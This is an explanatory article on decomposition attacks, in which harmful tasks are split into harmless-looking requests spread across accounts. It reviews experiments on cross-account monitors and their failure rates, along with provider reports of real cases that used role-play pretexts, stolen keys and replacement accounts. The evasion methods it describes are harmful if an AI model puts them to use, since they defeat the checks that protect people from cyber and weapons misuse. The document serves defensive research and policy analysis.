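Suppose the firm's travel desk asks about the finance director's trips every day from the same account. The firm could refuse the first question about those trips from any unfamiliar account and answer familiar accounts as usual. The travel desk would be refused once, on its first day, and its later questions would be answered. An attacker who asked from a new account would also be refused, and would fail if they did not try again.

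Sun and colleagues applied this rule to one necessary piece of each of their 91 tasks. When all the ordinary requests for a piece came from one stable group, the rule stopped every attack and blocked one benign request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (about 0.8%). When every ordinary user appeared new, the same rule blocked 17.5% of benign requests. The requests were identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from what the provider could recognise about its honest users.

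The researchers also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes, limiting the provider to refusing 1% of matched benign requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of arrangements ranged from 36% to 91%. They chose these arrangements as experimental conditions, without estimating how real users behave. A paid programming service with long-standing company accounts is presumably closer to the favourable extreme, and a free chatbot with no login closer to the unfavourable one.

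### What retries do to the limit

Most services let a user ask again after a refusal. If everyone may make up to *R* attempts at each request, the limit becomes:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*]))

*β* is the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, counting repeated attempts. *d* is the share of matched benign users the provider would have to turn away completely to stop every attack. *d* is 0.008 when ordinary users return in stable groups, 0.0506 in the median random arrangement and 0.175 when everyone appears new. The table gives the minimum attack success, as a percentage, when *β* is 1%.

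| Attempts allowed | Stable groups | Median arrangement | Everyone appears new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.2 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 37.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

Retries help the attacker. In the median arrangement, if 10,000 honest people each want one answer, about 506 of them want a piece that the provider would have to withhold. With one attempt each, 100 refusals turn away 100 of the 506, and the provider stops about 20% of attacks. With five attempts each, the provider has to refuse the same person five times, because it can't tell an attacker's fifth attempt from an honest user's. The same 100 refusals turn away only about 20 people, and the provider stops about 4% of attacks.

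Part of this effect depends on how the provider counts refusals of honest users. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts an honest user only once, and only if all their attempts fail. If *f* is the share of honest users who fail every attempt, minimum attack success is 1 − *f*/*d*, or zero if that is negative, however many attempts the provider allows. In the median arrangement, a provider willing to let 1% of honest users fail every attempt could hold attack success at 80% even with five attempts, but it would have to block about 4.8% of matched benign requests. The provider can therefore limit attack success despite retries, but only by refusing the same honest users repeatedly.

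The attacker also benefits more than the provider from seeing which requests are allowed or blocked, because the provider can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

### Ten policies on executable tasks

The limits apply to an ideal defender. To test how close real monitors come to these limits, Sun and colleagues needed tasks that an attacker could complete only by splitting them. They wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks related to cyberattacks, each with automatic tests for every piece and for the finished program, and used nine to develop the procedure. Two commercial models refused all the other 491. A 35-billion-parameter open model with its refusals removed then tried to complete each task on its own, and separately tried to split it. Sun and colleagues kept 262 tasks and dropped the rest because the pieces or the finished program didn't work.

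The researchers kept the 91 tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched benign requests. They needed these alternatives so that a policy couldn't identify the attacker by a quirk of wording. In 64 rounds, they rotated which request for a piece counted as the attacker's and which counted as honest, without changing the policy's input. A policy could therefore reduce attack success only by using evidence about who sent what or by blocking attackers and honest users alike.

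A policy met the researchers' standard if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The ten policies were a baseline with no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and one policy that was given the exact piece each request supplies. The table gives percentages for a single attempt. The "held-out" columns cover the 21 of 91 tasks that the researchers did not use to train the monitors or choose their thresholds. The "new" columns cover 23 tasks from separate families.

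| Policy | Attack success, held-out | Matched benign blocked, held-out | Attack success, new | Matched benign blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary, adapted from Chen and colleagues | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
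| Language model with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Language model with neutral summaries of requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Record of pieces, estimated from wording | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Record of pieces, exact | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy blocked more than 0.5% of unrelated requests, the limit for that group, so only the 1% limit on matched benign requests ruled any out. Among the policies that met it, the best let through 97.6% of attacks on the held-out tasks and 99.0% on the new ones. Three monitors that blocked few matched benign requests on the held-out tasks blocked many more on the new ones, because their thresholds did not transfer well. Poor thresholds explain only part of the failure, since even when the researchers chose the best thresholds for the new tasks, attack success was still 96% with the limit at 1% and 60% with the limit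 at 10%.

Exact knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. The exact policy in the table keeps one record for all accounts and far exceeds the 1% limit. Keeping a separate record for each account blocks no honest users but misses attackers who keep changing accounts.

A working monitor should block attackers' requests more often than honest requests for the same pieces. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the median ratio of the attackers' block rate to the honest block rate was 1.03. The running summary did better, with a median of 1.6, but none of its settings met the limit. It may have picked up a real signal that was too weak to use.

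Detection depended heavily on the amount of matched benign traffic from honest users, which the researchers varied when they reran the new tasks. With about 11.6 matched benign requests per attacker request, every policy within the limits let through at least 99.4% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second. With only one matched benign request per attacker request, the running summary let through 40% on the first attempt and 84% by the fifth.

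A separate check showed that the test could detect a successful defence. In this check, policies could learn a difference between attackers' first requests and honest ones. When attackers had one attempt, the word-based classifier reduced their success to about 9% and the estimated record reduced it to zero. When they had a second attempt, both success rates rose to about 99%.

### How far the result reaches

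The mathematical limits follow from their assumptions, so their relevance depends mainly on how well those assumptions describe a real service. The experimental results for individual monitors are less trustworthy because the researchers tested some of them under poor conditions.

Four of the eight monitors used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, because a planned test with a 35-billion-parameter model was too expensive. These judges also received at most 400 characters of each request, although the matched benign requests had a median length of 6,362. In nearly every matched benign request on the held-out tasks, the question began after that cutoff. TwinGate's encoders received only about 4% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate still had no usable setting within the limits, but they did not rerun the language-model judges as complete policies with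 longer inputs. The results for those judges are therefore weak evidence of how well a strong monitor would do.

When a 35-billion-parameter model was asked directly whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task, its AUC was 0.76. To catch every complete set, it had to flag 48% of the harmless ones. But a better judge may not be enough. The strongest experimental evidence for this is that the exact policy, which avoids these weaknesses because it doesn't use a language model, still failed to meet the limit.

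Much of the difficulty comes from how the researchers built the data. The number of benign requests the exact policy blocks depends on how many match each piece of a harmful task. The researchers created these matches themselves and aimed for at least ten per piece, which makes the 1% limit very demanding. If all ordinary users appear new, the limit allows a policy to block about 114 of the 11,393 requests. A policy that can't tell attackers from honest users needs at least ten of those blocks to stop one task, so it can stop at most about 11 of the 91 tasks.

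The limits apply when ordinary users want every piece of a task, and nobody has measured how many serious harms fit that description. They don't undermine detection in a narrow protected domain where a task requires a step that honest users rarely ask about, because the smallest count for that task would be close to zero. This study used only synthetic programming exercises, which give little guidance about biology or fraud.

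The one-attempt formula also assumes that the attacker's request looks just like an honest user's. This is reasonable for a careful attacker, but a monitor can do better than the formula suggests against a careless one who reuses phrases or sends requests in an unusual pattern. The average attacker may therefore be easier to catch than the one the formula describes, who is the hardest kind.

Finally, Sun and colleagues' analysis treats new accounts as free and unlimited. In the test on new tasks, an attack needed only three or four accounts on average, so a small charge per account would probably deter few determined attackers. A provider could hinder retries more by closing accounts after a block, or by using identity checks that make each replacement hard to obtain. Sun and colleagues accept that the limits they describe may not hold under such measures, which add evidence missing from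 the log or make attacks harder. A month later, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that monitoring across sessions will remain incomplete but can still make attacks harder. They also argued that evaluations should state which sessions and accounts a monitor can combine.

### Why other cross-account monitors look better

These results seem to contradict earlier studies in which monitors caught most distributed attacks. The clustering monitor caught 66% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of benign conversations, and TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of harmful tasks with a false-block rate below 0.2%. In the later tests, versions of both monitors blocked nothing within the limits.

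The studies differ mainly in whom they counted as benign users. Brown and colleagues took their benign traffic from recordings of coding and web-browsing agents. Their rules allowed ordinary software engineering and defensive security work but forbade the hacking exercises in their test, so someone practising on those exercises for an honest reason would have counted as an attacker. The TwinGate study by Sun and colleagues drew its benign requests from general instruction collections. Neither study compared attackers with honest users who wanted the same piece of a task, so both mainly measured whether a monitor can distinguish an attack from unrelated activity.

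TwinGate's overall false-block rate could therefore be low even if its rate among matched users is high. Suppose matched requests are 0.1% of benign traffic. A monitor that blocked all of them and 0.05% of other benign requests would have an overall false-block rate of about 0.15%. That is consistent with TwinGate's reported figure of less than 0.2%, but the monitor would refuse every benign user who asked for the same things as an attacker. TwinGate may not behave this way, but its published rate doesn't rule it out.

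The studies also define success differently. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught once the monitor refuses one harmful request. The later study counts an attack as successful if the attacker eventually gets every piece, even after several refusals. The first definition is reasonable if the provider investigates after a refusal and closes the accounts involved, but it overstates the protection if the attacker can continue.

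Repeated attempts didn't help the attacker in TwinGate's live test, apparently because the monitor's shared memory stored the failed attempts. But that memory would also store requests from honest users who want the same pieces of information. The monitor would then probably either block many of those requests or need a looser setting that also let attackers through.

The comparison also changes the monitors. The clustering monitor originally used GPT-4.1 mini as its judge and received each agent's actions and outputs. The adapted version used the 2-billion-parameter judge and received only requests, so its failure isn't evidence that the original design fails with its own judge and inputs. The high detection rates that Pramod and colleagues report don't conflict with the limits on detection across unlinked accounts, because each attack in their test takes place in a single conversation,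 where the requests are already linked.

The two sets of results are consistent if monitors can detect unusual activity across accounts but can't tell which of several people making the same request will misuse the answer. A provider could find out which problem it mainly faces by measuring the share of matched requests in its logs and checking whether their senders return through recognisable accounts.

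## What do providers do about suspicious accounts, and what does it cost users?

Sun and colleagues proved limits on monitors that rely only on the request log. A provider can also use payment records, network addresses and outside reports, and its staff can investigate an account and close it after an attack has begun. Most evidence on how well this works comes from cases that providers have published themselves.

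### Split tasks in real misuse

A malware project described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) closely resembles the attacks that researchers test. A Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts wanted software for controlling other people's computers and stealing their passwords. ChatGPT refused direct requests, so the operator asked for components that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. It closed the accounts and found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the users abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Splitting the task got past the refusals, but it may mainly have saved the operator time.

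An Iranian operator did much the same with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operator used free accounts in 16 single-member organisations to build fake login pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary web-development requests and spread it across smaller sessions. DecompBench shows the same pattern under controlled conditions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so we can't tell how large the effect was here.

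*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and collected the results across sessions. The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation, so the case is weak evidence that splitting alone would have worked. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

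A group in northern Yemen also used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding what the software was for and dividing the work so that no session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that it could run without Claude.

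One incident that researchers cite as a decomposition attack fits the definition less well. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* described accounts that produced résumés, references and interview answers for fictitious job applicants. Their behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had reported about a scheme with possible links to North Korea. Brown and colleagues treat this as a split task, and each piece did look ordinary. But OpenAI doesn't report that ChatGPT had refused the scheme as a whole, and the scheme was mainly meant to deceive employers.

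The other incident is the Las Vegas explosion, which killed one person and injured seven. Brown and colleagues, relying on news reports, say the man had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law. The questions came to light only after the explosion. Brown and colleagues don't report that ChatGPT refused an earlier request or that he separated the questions to avoid a refusal, so the case shows that harmless-looking questions can precede violence, but not that someone defeated a safeguard.

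A service can also cause harm that isn't visible in any single conversation, even when nobody has split up a task. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These characters talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product. The studio defrauded customers by telling them the people were real and charging them to keep talking, but Claude could not see this from inside a conversation.

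### What gives attackers away

Many of these attackers made mistakes that the ideal attacker in Sun and colleagues' proofs would not make. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for routine price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, but also had it write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed the operation's security practices.

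Using one service for everything also gives the provider more activity to connect. In a second case study of fraudulent job applicants, also called *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), OpenAI distinguished core operators, who automated the résumés and sought recruits, from likely contractors, who filled in applications and asked about their pay. OpenAI says that using AI at every step probably made the scheme more efficient but also "increased their exposure". A decomposition attack has the same weakness if the provider can link the accounts, because even subqueries that look harmless leave a record.

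Sometimes the decisive clue comes from outside the service. In another case, also published as *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI found that an email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a fact it could not have learned from the user's requests.

These examples probably make detection look easier than it is. Providers can publish only the cases they find, and careless attackers are easier to find. Someone who asks five ordinary questions from five accounts and keeps the plans and paperwork on a private computer would leave none of these clues.

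### From a blocked request to a closed account

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine automated detection with human investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. When OpenAI finds a violation, it bans the accounts and sometimes shares what it learns with partners. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the 20 months or so to October 2025. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

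A blocked request can prompt an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could help vaccine developers, but the application named a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had also begun using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

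To connect accounts, investigators can look at how people reach the service as well as what they ask. Anthropic traced one reseller's account through proxies (intermediate computers that hide a user's location) that it shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Such evidence can link two accounts even if their requests have nothing in common, which monitoring requests alone can't do. It can also be misleading, because unrelated customers of a commercial proxy service may share the same network address.

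Closing the accounts often only interrupts a determined group. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of the May bans, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of using two large pools of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. The first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, far more than a decomposition attack needs, and when Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

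### Evidence about the person or a higher price?

Some account measures let the provider learn something about the user, while others only make a new account more expensive. If the firm in the merger example requires staff to log in by name, it knows whether a question about the finance director's travel came from the travel desk or from an engineer. If it instead charges a dollar per account, it learns almost nothing about why anyone is asking, but the curious employee has to pay more to use several.

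A payment card can link two accounts that use it, but it is weak evidence of purpose. Identity verification links accounts more reliably, because most people have only one legal identity, and it makes returning after a ban harder. But a genuine passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do with an answer. A verified employer is better evidence of purpose, since staff at a hospital laboratory have obvious reasons to ask about infections and a stranger may not.

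Anthropic asks users to verify their identity when it detects possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or access from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. This avoids asking everyone for documents, but it may miss a decomposition attacker whose requests and connection both look normal.

Attackers also use other people's identities. The networks that resell access to Claude use stolen cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. A monitor that reads a whole account would have attributed the hacker's requests to an honest customer. Another group intercepted identity checks on other online services by having victims complete a genuine check and then taking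 over the verified session.

Many people can also use one account. The reseller's account that Anthropic traced through shared proxies appeared to belong to one customer but served more than a dozen. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A monitor like Magnet would have combined these strangers' requests into a single record.

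### Access for vetted users

In 2025, Anthropic could keep its protected domain narrow partly because it judged that its models gave experts little dangerous help. By September 2026, it no longer felt able to assure people of this. It had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, and it kept its Mythos models from the general public. A wider domain blocks more honest scientists, which makes exemptions for vetted users more important.

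Two of Anthropic's biology cases explain the change. Both researchers worked on toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifier let most of their work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it says other AI companies have taken similar steps.

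Vetting helps because it makes honest users recognisable. Sun and colleagues found that a provider can stop attacks with far fewer wrongful refusals when ordinary users return in groups that it recognises, and a programme for trusted users could create such groups deliberately. If scientists in the programme send 90% of the honest requests about a restricted subject, blocking the subject for everyone else would refuse 10% of those requests instead of all of them.

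The benefit depends on whether membership is good evidence of purpose, which it may not be for state research. In another of Anthropic's cases, a bird flu researcher at a credible institution was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, and could have passed an identity check and answered questions about their purpose honestly.

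A programme for trusted users also gives attackers a new target. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed, but the group stole working keys from at least one company that used Claude.

Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it reviewed. This could mean that the restrictions worked, that few attackers had access, or that some activity went unnoticed. There is better evidence that restrictions divert people to other models. The bird flu researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited help. Engineers at Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models, reportedly gave up on extracting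 Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. Anthropic says the engineers chose these models because they considered their safeguards weaker.

### What users give up

Some business customers have *zero data retention* terms, under which the provider doesn't store the content of their requests and answers. A law firm or hospital may need such terms to protect its clients. But under these terms the provider can't go back to an earlier subquery when a later one makes it look suspicious, and it can't use a monitor that needs stored history.

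The biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the May bans. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biology capabilities. This requirement would force honest customers who need confidentiality to choose between privacy and the most capable service.

Investigators who read stored conversations can also learn a lot about people whom nobody suspects. While investigating the copying of its models, Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed conversations with their own users into Claude. In doing so, they exposed names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom probably had no idea that Anthropic would receive this information.

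Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) lets analysts study how people use a model while exposing less of users' private conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and Clio groups similar summaries. Analysts read descriptions of the groups instead of individual conversations. They can then see, for example, that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam.

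Clio is less suited to stopping decomposition attacks. Brown and colleagues argue that regrouping all past conversations at intervals is too slow and expensive for live monitoring. Grouping by subject could also put the pieces of a split task in different groups, as it did in an early version of their monitor. And to ban anyone, a provider has to trace a group back to particular accounts, which removes the privacy that the summaries gave those users.

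Suspicion can fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it does not claim they intended harm and naming them could hurt them. It still banned their accounts, in several cases for using Claude from an unsupported region. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

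Identity checks exclude honest users too. Suppose a provider asks 10,000 suspicious accounts for documents, and 9,000 of them belong to honest users. If 3% of those users have no document that the system accepts, the provider would ban 270 honest people. Employer checks are even harder on students, independent researchers and people between jobs, who may have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them. These checks could also let through a state laboratory with a secret weapons project, since it could supply better paperwork than any of these users.

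### Who can check the results?

The number of bans shows how active a provider is, but not what share of attackers it catches or how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases for being notable and new, not typical. OpenAI says it can't judge on its own how well the job scheme worked, because it saw only a small part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misuse rarely stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

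Providers also have an interest in how these cases look. Reporting a disrupted attack makes a company look vigilant, and several of the firms that Anthropic accuses of copying its models are its competitors. The reports may still be accurate, and some include unflattering details, such as the operator who returned within days. But outsiders can't examine the conversations, so they have to trust the provider about who the attackers were, how much help they received and which safeguard stopped them.

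Independent research doesn't fill this gap. In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe detecting threats after release as largely underexplored and propose detailed logs for later investigation. They argue for monitoring but don't measure how well account enforcement works.

Even providers may lose some of their ability to see misuse. In June 2025, Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that providers would lose this visibility. The timing was too pessimistic, since Anthropic was still finding state groups and criminals on its service in August 2026. But one of these users, probably a consultant, had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on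 local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the account.
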